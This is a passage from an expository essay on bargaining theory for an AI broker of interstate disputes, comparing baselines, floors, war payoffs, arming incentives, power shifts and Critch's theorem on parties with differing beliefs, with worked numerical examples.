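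The drawback is that B gets nearly the whole surplus. By the same logic, a baker who has already baked a loaf should sell it for a cent. When both sides can act, the proposal averages over which of them has the initiative, which makes the result less extreme. It still rewards some conditional threats, such as a promise to ruin any plan that favours B, but the reward depends on how much the threatener would gain if the other side gave way, not on how much harm it could do.

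### A baseline or a floor

Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, distinguish two ways to use what a state would get by walking away. A broker can treat it as the baseline from which gains are measured, or as a floor that any acceptable deal must meet, with gains measured from another point. With a baseline, the broker subtracts each state's no-deal payoff from its payoff under the deal and maximises the product of what is left. With a floor, it maximises the product of the full payoffs among the deals that meet the floor.

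In the river example, if we treat the no-deal payoffs (0.3, 0.1) as floors and measure gains from zero, the split stays at 0.5 because both states already get more than their floors. A's no-deal payoff affects the deal only if it exceeds 0.5.

| A's no-deal payoff (B's is 0.1) | A's share if it is a baseline | A's share if it is a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
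| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Economists call this pattern the outside-option principle. Ray and Vohra trace the case for it to a 1989 paper by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, who supported it with laboratory experiments and a model of alternating offers. If A can get 0.3 elsewhere and the talks would give it 0.5, its threat to leave is not credible. The threat changes the deal only when A would get more by leaving, and B then has to offer just enough to keep A in the talks.

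A floor also protects a state that would lose heavily if talks failed. Suppose B's no-deal payoff is −0.4 instead of 0.1. If the no-deal payoffs are the baseline, A's share rises from 0.6 to 0.85. With only a floor, A's share stays at 0.5, which A still prefers to its no-deal payoff of 0.3. A state's weakness therefore does not lower its share as long as the other state's floor is met.

In direct talks, whose result the broker need not reproduce, skilled bargainers would treat a no-deal payoff as either a floor or a baseline to subtract, depending on how a party comes to receive it. Ray and Vohra cite a 1986 model by Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky in which an outside event may end the talks and leave both parties with their breakdown payoffs, so the bargainers subtract those payoffs. In other models, they subtract what they receive while talks continue. For example, if A and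 B keep drawing 0.3 and 0.1 from the river during years of negotiation, those amounts are the baseline. But if A could get 0.3 only by quitting the talks and buying water from a third state, that option is a floor.

A broker that sets floors still needs a baseline. Ray and Vohra point out that if a party's disagreement payoff and its individual threat are the same, scale invariance requires the rule to subtract that payoff. The broker has to identify another point as zero. With floors of (0.3, 0.1), the treaty baseline of (0.2, 0.4) would give A a payoff of 0.4, which also satisfies both floors.

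When several states negotiate, some can threaten to leave together. Ray and Vohra prove that, under their axioms, such a threat sets only a floor that the deal must meet, not a baseline from which gains are measured. The axiom that rules out the baseline is mild. If the rule picks one deal over another and no group can block either, it must still pick the first after some enlargement of everyone's payoffs in both.

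In one of their examples, three parties can share a total of 1, and the first two could get 0.8 without the third. Those two would split the 0.8 equally, so each could expect 0.4 from leaving. Giving one of them 0.4 is enough to stop them, because that party would gain nothing by leaving. The solution therefore gives 0.4 to one of the pair and 0.3 to each of the other two parties. Either member of the pair could receive the 0.4, so the broker would have to treat two identical states differently, perhaps choosing between them by tossing a coin.

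### Precedents as reference points

States often measure an offer against an earlier agreement or a neighbour's treaty. Sunil Gupta and Zvi Livne built this into a bargaining rule in *Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome* (1988). Their rule starts from a reference outcome that both parties prefer to disagreement and moves in a straight line toward the ideal point until it reaches the Pareto frontier.

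Suppose an expired agreement gave A and B 0.4 each, and their no-deal payoffs are again 0.3 and 0.1. A could get at most 0.9, since B would refuse less than 0.1, and B could likewise get at most 0.7. The line from (0.4, 0.4) toward (0.9, 0.7) meets the frontier where A gets 0.525. The no-deal payoffs affect this result only by limiting the most each state could get. If B's no-deal payoff fell to zero, A's share would rise from 0.525 to 0.533, whereas under the usual baseline it would rise from 0.6 to 0.65.

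The reference outcome thus weakens the influence of power without removing it. It works best when one precedent stands out, such as an agreement that both sides honoured for decades. If there are several precedents, each state will cite the one that favours it, and the two will dispute which past arrangement should set the baseline.

### Threat advantage and justice

Philosophers have argued about these baselines since the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) credits Braithwaite as the first professional philosopher to apply formal game theory to an ethical problem. Braithwaite (1955) arbitrated between the two musical neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist. His solution gave the trumpeter 26 evenings for every 17 the pianist got. The trumpeter preferred both playing at once to silence, while the pianist preferred silence, so the trumpeter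 had less to lose by threatening to play every evening.

Rawls used the case in *A Theory of Justice* to reject this way of reasoning, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice." The trumpeter's tolerance for noise gives him no better claim to the evenings. For Rawls, an acceptable bargain must start from a morally acceptable situation, so the baseline needs a moral defence before anyone applies a formula.

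Those who see morality as an arrangement for mutual advantage reply that people have reason to follow rules only if they are better off with the rules than without them, and that how well they would do without the rules depends partly on their power. Many accepted institutions, such as wage bargaining, let bargaining strength affect the terms. On this view, Rawls has to explain why the stronger party should comply with a rule that ignores its strength.

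The reply is a convincing argument that no state should get less than its no-deal payoff. But a state has a reason to sign anything that beats that payoff, so mutual advantage alone does not require the broker to split the gains from that point. Kohlberg and Neyman's applications also show how far a party's bargaining value can be from what it deserves. One of them, a model of corruption, calculates the value of a public official's power to grant building permits. Even if the model predicts the bribe correctly, the official has no right to the money.

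David Gauthier tried to keep mutual advantage while excluding coercion. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he required the parties to bargain from a position that satisfies a proviso adapted from John Locke, under which nobody may better their own situation through interaction that worsens another's. Each party starts with what it could have gained without taking advantage of the other. In the river example, A could not count its ability to flood the valley, because that ability would be worth nothing to A if B were not there to threaten.

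Gauthier defends the proviso on grounds of stability. He imagines masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves agree to go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off, since the masters would no longer need to use coercion and the slaves would no longer suffer it. But without coercion, the former slaves would have no reason to keep serving. Similarly, a defeated state that signs a treaty under duress may stop complying once it recovers.

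A broker would find the proviso hard to apply because it would have to decide which of today's holdings came from past coercion and how far back to look. Few borders would be undisputed. The proviso also does not equalize starting points, so a state rich in natural resources would keep that advantage.

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), which discusses Braithwaite's musicians at length, Brian Barry distinguished justice as mutual advantage, in which the terms reflect what each party could get without agreement, from justice as impartiality, in which people must be able to defend the terms without appealing to their bargaining power. Barry favoured impartiality. The distinction matters to a broker's designers because they might promise impartiality and then install a formula that starts from the balance of power.

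Rawls modelled a fair start with the original position, in which people choose principles without knowing which role they will have. Binmore (2007) argues that everyday fairness norms have the same structure. Suppose two governments had to choose a baseline for the river, each with an equal chance of being A or B. Since both value water in proportion to its amount, every baseline in the table would give each an expected share of 0.5. If they disliked risk, they would choose the equal start, which gives each 0.5 for certain. Either way, they would have a reason to exclude threats, because a baseline that rewards threats would lead both to spend money preparing threats.

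In practice, A will still refuse the equal start if it can get 0.7 by leaving, so any deal the broker proposes would have to give A at least that much.

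## Using the expected result of a war as the baseline

Armed rivals may go to war if they don't reach a deal, so the baseline may be the payoff each state expects from a war. This baseline is unusually hard to use because the states may disagree about who would win and can change the odds by arming.

### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things both sides value, so both would do better to settle beforehand.

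Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and each values its share in proportion to its size. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount *c* and B an amount *d*, so war is worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *d* to B. Both states prefer peace if A's share is between

*p* − *c* and *p* + *d*

This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is the total cost of the war.

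Suppose A would win with probability 0.7, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.2. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.1 to B, so they can save 0.3 in total by not fighting. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.6 to 0.9. A would refuse an equal split because it expects more from fighting.

Fearon proves that such a range exists under three assumptions: there is a true probability that A would win, neither state likes risk, and the states can divide whatever they are fighting over. States can usually meet the last assumption, even though it often looks false, by paying each other, linking the dispute to another one, or drawing lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When the great powers quarrelled over the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War, the two candidates could in theory have taken turns as king, but no one at home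 would have tolerated it.

Risk aversion widens the range. If B has the square-root utility of the running example and war still reduces its utility by 0.2, war is worth 0.1 to B, as before. But a guaranteed 1% of the territory is now also worth 0.1 to B, so A could demand up to 99%.

### Dividing what peace saves

Every deal in the range is better than war for both states, so the broker still has to choose one. If it uses the war payoffs as the baseline, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all split the saved 0.3 equally. A gets 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, and B gets 0.25. In general, A's share is

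*p* + (*d* − *c*)/2

If the broker instead starts from an equal split and uses the war payoffs only as minimums, it raises A's share from 0.5 to 0.6 and no further.

Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict*, argue that strength should also affect how the parties share what they save by not fighting. In their example, two siblings dispute an inheritance of ten euros. A legal fight would waste seven euros, leaving two for the sibling with the better lawyer and one for the other. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions split the seven euros equally, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics object that the better lawyer would also help in a fight over those seven euros. The siblings should therefore first take two and one, then take what each would get from a fight over the remaining seven, and repeat this with whatever that fight would waste.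 The totals converge to 6.67 and 3.33, the same two-to-one ratio as in the original fight.

This method gives A six-sevenths of the territory, or about 0.86. It assumes that A and B could fight over the remaining 30% of the territory at 30% of the cost while respecting what they had already settled. Esteban and Sákovics point out that countries at war sometimes keep partial agreements, such as not bombing civilian targets. But a war over a border strip can cost nearly as much as a war over a province, and A would then have less power over the later portions.

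Models of direct talks produce settlements at both ends of the range. In one of Fearon's models, A can seize territory, and B must then accept the loss or fight. If A knows B's costs, it takes 0.9, which leaves B with exactly what war would give it. In Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), the states can exchange offers for as long as they like, and either can attack. If they know each other's costs and currently hold half each, B offers A 0.6, just enough to stop it fighting.

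| How the war payoffs affect the deal | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (equal split, which A refuses) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Floors on an equal split | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Baseline, with the saving split equally | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Baseline, with the saving split in proportion to the war payoffs | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| A takes as much as B will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.10 |

### The case for starting from war

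The main argument for a war baseline is that states will not keep to a division that is far from matching their power. Powell's model supports this when the states are unsure of each other's costs of war. In one version, each believes that the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The risk of war then depends only on the gap *g* between A's chance of winning and its present share of the territory. It equals *g* − *g*² for gaps up to 0.5 and stays at 25% for larger ones. If A has a 70% chance of winning but holds only half of the territory, the risk is 16%. If A already holds 70%, the risk is zero.

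In Powell's model, war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power, whether or not power is equal. This holds whatever the states believe about the costs of war, provided that neither likes risk. It contradicts two older theories, one that equal power keeps the peace and another that a dominant power does. Statistical studies of those theories had reached conflicting results, and Powell suggests that this may be partly because they did not control for the existing division of benefits.

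Powell's result is a good reason to keep a deal within the bargaining range. It is a weaker reason to split the saving equally, because when costs are known, the dissatisfied state in Powell's model gets its war payoff and none of the saving. The model also assumes the deal leaves the balance of power unchanged, which is often false when territory changes hands.

### The case against

The war baseline gives the militarily stronger state a larger share of the benefits of peace. A's share is 0.75 whether it is defending its own province or trying to take B's. If A is strong because of an earlier conquest, the broker rewards it for that conquest again.

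As with any baseline set at breakdown, the side that war would harm more gets less. If the harm to B were 0.3 instead of 0.2, perhaps because its largest cities lie close to the border, A's share would rise from 0.75 to 0.80 under the war baseline but stay at 0.60 with floors.

A state also gets a larger share if its leaders are indifferent to casualties. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, but a broker may well meet such leaders. If A's rulers ignore the 0.1 that war would cost their country, they value war at 0.7, and the war baseline gives them 0.80. Floors protect B less well here because A's minimum is actually higher, so A's share under floors rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

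A defender can reply that the broker did not create these facts and that a state which ignores them will be unpleasantly surprised. Esteban and Sákovics take a similar view, which they trace to Thomas Hobbes. They want to explain which agreements the parties can reach, whether or not those agreements are morally good, and they direct moral criticism at the conditions under which the parties bargain. This is reasonable for a theorist, but a broker that recommends a deal as even-handed has to defend the deal itself.

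### Whose odds?

Under the war baseline, A's share rises by 0.01 for every percentage point added to its estimated chance of winning. Both states therefore have a large stake in who makes the estimate, and their own initial estimates may differ widely.

Fearon illustrates the danger with two parties who can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. If both expect even odds, a fight is worth $30 to each, and they can agree on any split that gives both at least that much. If each is certain of winning, each wants at least $80 and no deal is possible. More generally, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1 plus the total cost of war as a share of the prize.

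In the territory example, that limit is 1.3. If A estimates its chance of winning at 0.8 and B estimates its own at 0.4, A insists on 0.7 and B on 0.2, which leaves a narrow range. If B's estimate rises to 0.6, B insists on 0.4 and the range disappears.

Japan and Russia were in roughly this position in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" meant 90%, the estimates added up to 1.4, and a deal would have been possible only if the losses from war exceeded 40% of the value of what was at stake. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria, and Japan attacked. Fearon attributes much of the disagreement to things only Japan knew. Its intelligence service clearly understood Russian weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew how much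 their largely untested army had improved.

Disagreements about a war's likely result can also come from nationalism or from the difficulty of predicting a war, but Fearon argues that fully rational states would disagree only if they had different information. By pooling their information, they could reach a common estimate and find a deal. They hold back because a state that reveals its plans may lose the advantage of having them, and because bluffing can win concessions.

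One way for a broker to handle the disagreement is to calculate each state's war payoff from that state's own estimate, which gives the same split as averaging the two estimates. In the first example above, B's figure implies that A would win with probability 0.6, so the average is 0.7 and A again gets 0.75. But a state that raised its estimate by 0.1 would gain 0.05 of the territory, so this method rewards overconfidence and bluffing.

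The broker could also make its own forecast, perhaps with confidential information from both sides, but a state that disagreed would still judge the deal by its own estimate. If A believed that it would win with probability 0.9, it would want at least 0.8 and reject the 0.75 that follows from the broker's 0.7. The proposal could also reveal secrets. If a broker in 1904 had learned how strong Japan was and then proposed generous terms for it, Russia could have inferred Japan's strength from them. Even an accurate forecast could do harm if it convinced A that this was a good time to attack.

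It is safer to look for a deal that both states prefer to war under a wide range of estimates. With the costs above, a share of 0.75 for A satisfies both states if A's true chance of winning is anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85. A share of 0.6, A's floor, fails as soon as A's chance exceeds 0.7. The best practical argument for splitting the saving is that it gives each state a margin of 0.15 over war, whereas the floor gives A none.

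When the states are more evenly matched, the floor also means the broker need not settle some disagreements about the odds. For any chance of victory between 0.3 and 0.6, neither state expects more than half from a war, so the equal split stands even if A and B give different estimates within that range.

The broker also needs to know how much each state would suffer in a war. In Fearon's model, A and B can agree on the odds of winning and still fight, because A does not know how much B is willing to suffer and so demands too much.

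### How the rule affects arming

The analysis so far has assumed that the states' weapons are fixed. But if a broker's rule gives more territory to the state more likely to win a war, each state has a reason to improve its odds before the talks begin. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) modelled this incentive in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*. In their model, two states contest some land, and each divides its workforce between making weapons and producing goods. More weapons improve a state's chance of winning a war but leave fewer workers to use the land. Each state decides how many weapons to make knowing which rule will divide the land.

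Two of the three rules compared in the model use war as the baseline: the egalitarian solution, here called splitting the surplus, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The third, equal sacrifice, instead makes both states fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount. Earlier theorists had used equal sacrifice to analyse a bankruptcy problem in the Talmud.

When the two states have equal resources, they arm most under splitting the surplus, less under Kalai–Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. All three rules give each state half of the land, so the extra weapons reduce output without gaining either state more land. Both states are therefore best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under splitting the surplus.

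Suppose, for example, that each state's utility is the square root of its share of the land, war costs nothing beyond the weapons already bought, and the states begin with even odds. War then has an expected utility of 0.5 for each state, the same as getting a quarter of the land for certain. Now suppose A buys enough weapons to raise its chance of winning to 0.6.

| Rule | A's share at even odds | A's share when it would win with probability 0.6 |
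|---|---|---|
| Splitting the surplus | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| War payoffs as floors on an equal split | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The new weapons raise A's war payoff to 0.6 and lower B's to 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Splitting the surplus produces a deal with the same gap. Equal sacrifice depends on the ideal payoffs, which change less. B would now settle for 16% of the land rather than 25%, so the most A could get rises from 75% to 84%. Because A would already have most of the land, the extra 9% raises its ideal payoff by only 0.05, while losing that land lowers B's payoff by 0.1. B's ideal payoff falls by 0.07, so the gap between the ideals is only 0.12.

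The advantage of equal sacrifice thus comes from diminishing returns. If each state valued land in proportion to its amount, the two gaps would be the same and all the rules in the table except the floors would reward weapons equally. In the earlier territory example, equal sacrifice also gives A 0.75, because each state then falls 0.15 short of its ideal, which is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B.

Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash solution out of their proof because it is hard to compare algebraically with the other solutions, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky. They did not study floors. The example suggests that floors would remove the reward for a modest military advantage, but not for a large one. Once A's chance of winning passed about 0.71, A's floor would exceed half of the land. B would also have to keep some weapons, since otherwise A could be almost sure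 of winning with very few weapons of its own.

The ranking can fail when the states are very different or when the contested land matters little compared with what they already own. The rules then give the states different shares, and a state may prefer a rule that leads to more weapons because that rule gives it more land. In the simulations, equal sacrifice stopped being the best rule for both states only when the differences were substantial, and neither of the other two rules was ever best for both. A broker between a great power and a small neighbour could not rely on the ranking.

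The states must also believe, before they arm, that the deal will follow the rule. Diplomats routinely condemn threats, which can look hypocritical when every country is arming. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that these condemnations may help maintain norms that limit the influence of weapons.

### When the rivals also trade

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) extended the analysis to two countries that make different goods from a disputed resource. They can trade if they settle peacefully, while a war ends trade and gives the winner everything. The model includes the Nash solution alongside equal sacrifice and splitting the surplus. When the countries are equal and all three rules lead to some arming, arming is lowest under equal sacrifice, higher under the Nash solution, and highest under splitting the surplus.

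Suppose the gains from trade are so large that a country is as well off with half of the resource and a trading partner as with all of it and no partner. Countries preparing for war spend half of their resources on weapons. Those expecting the Nash solution spend a fifth, and those expecting equal sacrifice spend nothing. Those expecting to split the surplus spend either a third or, if each expects the other not to arm, nothing.

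Equal sacrifice can support unarmed peace here because each country would ideally leave its partner enough of the resource to produce goods for trade, rather than take as much as it can. The ideal payoffs then do not depend on what either side would get in a war, so weapons cannot improve the deal. Under the Nash solution, the war payoffs always matter and both countries always arm.

These results are encouraging for rivals with valuable trade, but the model covers only one round of bargaining. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that if the countries have to negotiate again later and cannot commit to future terms, one may prefer a war that eliminates its rival and ends the need to keep arming. They also leave open how the rules compare when one country is too poor to buy the weapons it wants.

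### Peace talks and hidden weapons

In the models above, each state can see the other's weapons. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) studies states that arm in secret. Two states contest a prize, and a war would destroy part of it. Each state first decides whether to buy weapons that would make it strong. A strong state would probably beat a weak one, and equally strong states have even odds. The two states then negotiate without knowing each other's strength.

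Some risk of war is unavoidable in this model. If the states were sure they would never fight, each would secretly go without weapons to save the cost. But if neither had weapons, each would be tempted to arm secretly and dominate the other.

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a strong state would beat a weak one seven times in eight, and becoming strong costs 14% of the prize. By the formulas of Meirowitz and colleagues, each state arms with probability 60% without peace talks. War breaks out whenever both have armed, so its probability is 36%. Direct talks that reduce the risk of war at any given level of arming raise both probabilities. With the best possible mediator, the probability that each state arms falls to 53% and the probability of war falls to 25%.

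Direct talks backfire because they make arming safer. The main deterrent to arming is the risk of a ruinous war with another strong state. When talks allow two strong states to settle some of the time, that risk falls and more states arm, which causes more wars than the talks prevent. Outside help can have a similar effect. In *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2022) found that interventions which indiscriminately make war less destructive raise the probability of conflict.

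The mediator does better by controlling information. Each state privately reports its strength, and the mediator then proposes terms. In this example, when a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator usually proposes 70% for the strong state, which is what it would expect from a war, but about 7% of the time it proposes an equal split. It also sometimes proposes an equal split to two strong states, so a strong state offered half cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak, and it accepts. Weak states therefore get better terms than in direct talks, while strong ones get no more on average than they would by fighting. This reduces the reward for arming, even though the mediator is only trying to settle the current dispute. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no institution without its own information or money could do better, even one designed to discourage arming.

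This result favours using war payoffs as a floor rather than as a baseline. The best mediator keeps strong states at their war payoffs, whereas a broker that also gave them half of the saving from avoiding war would make weapons more valuable. However, the extra share protects a deal against errors in the estimated odds, so a larger margin over war makes a refusal less likely today but gives both states more reason to arm before the next dispute.

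The mediator also has to be able to give up. If two states that both claimed to be strong could always count on a settlement, weak states would claim to be strong too. The mediator must therefore let some of these talks fail, knowing that war will follow. Meirowitz and colleagues interviewed an experienced mediator from the Council of Europe, who confirmed that a credible threat to quit matters in practice. Their results still hold if there is a small chance that the mediator cannot quit or that the states reopen talks without it. An AI broker that was always available and always offered another proposal would not meet this condition, so its designers would have to make it withdraw from some disputes it could still settle.

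## When power shifts after the deal is signed

A deal may stop fitting the balance of power if that balance shifts after signing. In the territory dispute, A would win a war with probability 0.7, war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.2, and the war baseline gave A a share of 0.75. Suppose B rearms after signing and A's chance of winning falls to 0.4. The same formula would then give A 0.45. B could expect 0.4 from a war, after costs, but gets only 0.25 under the old deal, so it will demand new terms. A broker without enforcement powers cannot hold B to the old ones.

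A can foresee this and may decide to fight while it is still stronger, which political scientists call preventive war. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. The cause is a commitment problem. Both states would gain if B could credibly promise not to use its future strength, but A has no reason to believe such a promise.

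### When A would rather fight now

Suppose both states give the whole period after the shift four times the weight of the present. Holding all of the territory throughout is then worth 1 + 4 = 5. A war would settle ownership for good, giving A an expected 0.6 in each period, or 3.0 in total.

The most B can hand over today is the whole territory, worth 1. If the broker's formula gives A 0.45 after that, A's total is 1 + 4 × 0.45 = 2.8. A prefers war, even though it would waste 30% of the prize.

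B could offer more, however. Once B is stronger, a war would give it 0.4 per period, so it gains nothing by breaking a deal that gives it 0.4 and A 0.6. In this case, A fights because of the rule it expects the broker to apply later.

| Rule after the shift | A's later share | A's total if it also holds everything today | A's choice (war is worth 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War payoffs as the baseline, with the saving split equally | 0.45 | 2.8 | War |
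| War payoffs as floors on an equal split | 0.50 | 3.0 | Indifferent |
| B gets only its war payoff | 0.60 | 3.4 | Peace |

No rule would help if A's chance of winning were going to fall below 0.3, because B could then expect more than 0.5 a period from a later war. That would leave A with less than 0.5 a period, for a total below 3.0.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. It applies when states share a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can use force to lock in a share at the price of destroying part of the stream. War is unavoidable if

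(B's later war payoff, valued today) − (B's war payoff today) > (all the benefits) − (both states' war payoffs today)

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what peace would save. As in the example, B can give up everything now, but later it can credibly give up only what it could not win by fighting. With A's chance falling to 0.4, B's war payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.6, a shift of 1.1. Peace saves 5 − 3.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is more than the shift, so a deal exists. If A's chance fell to 0.2 instead, the shift would be 1.9 and no deal would exist.

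Caring more about the future makes the problem worse, because whatever B hands over today then matters less. If the future counted for far more than four times the present, war would become unavoidable whenever A's chance was going to fall below about 0.4, instead of 0.3.

Powell shows that an advantage from striking first causes war in the same way. A state that talks instead of attacking lets its rival attack first, which shifts power toward the rival. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize. If a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when its rival does, no division of the prize satisfies both sides. Long talks can therefore be dangerous in themselves, and a broker might have to get both states to pull their armies back from the border before it proposes any terms.

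Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The calculation above assumes that one war settles the matter forever, but a defeated B might recover. If B recovered halfway through the later period, and the formula then gave A 0.45, war would be worth only 2.7 to A, so A would accept the 2.8 it turned down before. Preventive war is most tempting to a state that thinks it can cripple its rival permanently.

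### Why AI could speed up the shift

Power has usually shifted slowly enough for states to adjust, but the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that industrialisation shifts it faster than the international order can follow. Advanced AI could speed up these shifts further, since a new model can spread through an army's planning, cyber operations and weapons design without the years it takes to build a fleet.

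The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to a race for artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. It argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. In the territory example, if superintelligence would reduce A's chance of winning to zero, B could credibly promise A no more than 0.2 per period. A's best total would then be 1.8, below the 3.0 it expects from fighting now.

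A can prefer war without being sure that B will succeed. Suppose the odds stay at 0.7 if B fails, and the broker will reapply the war baseline either way. A then prefers war when it thinks B's chance of success is above about 36%, even if it could hold the whole territory until then.

This argument rests on a model that leaves out some things that favour peace. To attack, A would have to know where B's research stands and believe that an attack could stop it, even though B may have copies of its AI models in many places. A might also prefer to speed up its own research. But the model does show a danger for a broker. The clearer it is that the broker's later proposals will follow the balance of power, the more reason a declining state has to fight before the balance changes.

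### Land that brings power

The deal itself can shift power, because territory provides soldiers, industry and defensible borders. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, showed that a state will often make a concession that leads to further demands rather than fight.

In his model, one state demands a division of the territory in each round, and the other accepts or fights. Each state's odds of winning a war depend on how much land it held in the previous round. If the odds change smoothly with land, war never happens. Accepting gives the second state another period of peace but a weaker position afterwards, and the first state demands just enough to leave it indifferent between accepting and fighting.

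Suppose A and B each hold half of the territory, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and the states weigh the future as before. If land had no effect on power, A could take 20% of the territory at once and would then stop. Because land does affect power, B resists harder and A can take only 4% in a round. But A can repeat this every round, and by the thirteenth B has ceased to exist without any fighting.

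Whether B disappears depends on how strongly land affects a state's chance of winning a war. Where an extra tenth of the territory raises that chance by less than ten percentage points, small concessions lead to a stable division from almost any starting point. Where it raises the chance by more, the larger state gradually absorbs all or nearly all of the smaller one. Fearon shows that these patterns hold for almost any way of bargaining in which both states can choose to fight in every round.

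A broker that recalculated the war baseline each round could do worse than this. A's chance of winning equals its share of the land, so the formula would give A its present holdings plus 0.05 in every round. That is slightly more than the 4% B will tolerate. If B foresaw the whole series, it would expect a total of 1.38 from the broker's proposals and 1.5 from an immediate war, so it would fight in the first round. Each proposal looks moderate on its own, and each would give both states more than a war if the division then lasted.

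War can also break out when a small concession greatly changes the odds of winning. Fearon gives the example of a river that protects both capitals. A state that gives up its own bank loses its main defence, so it may fight for land that is worth little in itself. In his model, a jump of any size in the odds can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell found that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes trivial compared with the benefits of a long future. If war instead destroys a fifth of all future benefits, the odds must jump by at least 25 percentage points to guarantee a war, and few rivers or mountain ridges matter that much.

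War can also break out when territory comes in fixed pieces. If A is dissatisfied, a sufficiently patient B will fight rather than hand over even the smallest piece. According to Chadefaux, the peaceful result also depends on both states being equally patient, and it can fail when a third state joins the bargaining.

A broker will therefore make mistakes if it treats the ridge and the revenue from a gas field as interchangeable just because a state values them equally today. Where it has a choice, it should compensate a dissatisfied state with benefits that do not add to military strength.

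### When the states expect different futures

So far A and B have agreed about how power will shift, but rivals often disagree. Critch's main theorem is about a machine that serves two parties who know their beliefs differ. The proof has four steps.

1. The parties choose the machine's policy before it observes anything. An efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with each party's expectation worked out from that party's own beliefs.
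2. These weights can be read as probabilities. Imagine a hidden coin, weighted to match them. On one side, the world works as A believes and A's utility is the one to maximise. On the other, the same is true of B. An efficient policy for the two parties is also the best policy for a single decision-maker who faces this coin.
3. A single decision-maker learns from evidence. If A gave an event a probability of 0.9 and B gave it 0.1, then after the event the decision-maker should multiply the odds in favour of A's side of the coin by nine.
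4. The machine must therefore change its weights in the same way, and give more weight to the utility of the party that predicted better.

If the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

Critch illustrates the theorem with two people who disagree about the colour of a cake, and the same numbers can be applied to two states. Suppose each state values a whole seabed at 30, half of it at 20 and none of it at 0. Each is 90% sure that its own army will be the stronger in five years. They start with equal weights and agree that the machine will divide the seabed when the five years are up.

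If A turns out to be stronger, the weights become 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Giving A everything scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while an equal split scores 20, so A gets the whole seabed. If B turns out to be stronger, B gets it. Each state expects 27 from this policy when it signs, so both prefer it to a guaranteed half. If each were only 60% sure it would be stronger, giving everything to the better forecaster would score 18, less than an equal split, so the machine would divide the seabed equally.

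In effect the states are making a bet, and at least one of them is badly mistaken. Their expectations add up to 54, but the seabed is worth a combined 30 if one state takes it all and 40 if they share it. So on any single forecast, the policy leaves the states worse off on average than an equal split would. A defender can say that a broker which refused the bet would be putting its own judgement above both states'. This is a fair reply when the states have exchanged their evidence and still disagree, which is the case the theorem covers, but it is much weaker when one of them is acting on a boast by its generals. Critch also says that the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic if one party knows the other has seen evidence it hasn't seen itself.

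### Would the loser keep the deal?

Critch and Russell point out that the bet makes agreement easier only if the parties are still willing to honour it after they learn who won. A machine with full control of the seabed could settle the bet without asking the parties again, but a broker that only proposes terms would need the loser's continuing consent.

Suppose the weaker state could still get a payoff of 8 by fighting for the seabed. It would then fight rather than accept nothing. The broker can reduce the stakes so that the loser always keeps a fifth of the seabed. If intermediate shares have proportionate values, this is worth 8 to the loser and leaves the winner 26. Each state then expects 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 8 = 24.2 when it signs. That is less than 27 but better than a certain 20, and the loser has no reason to fight.

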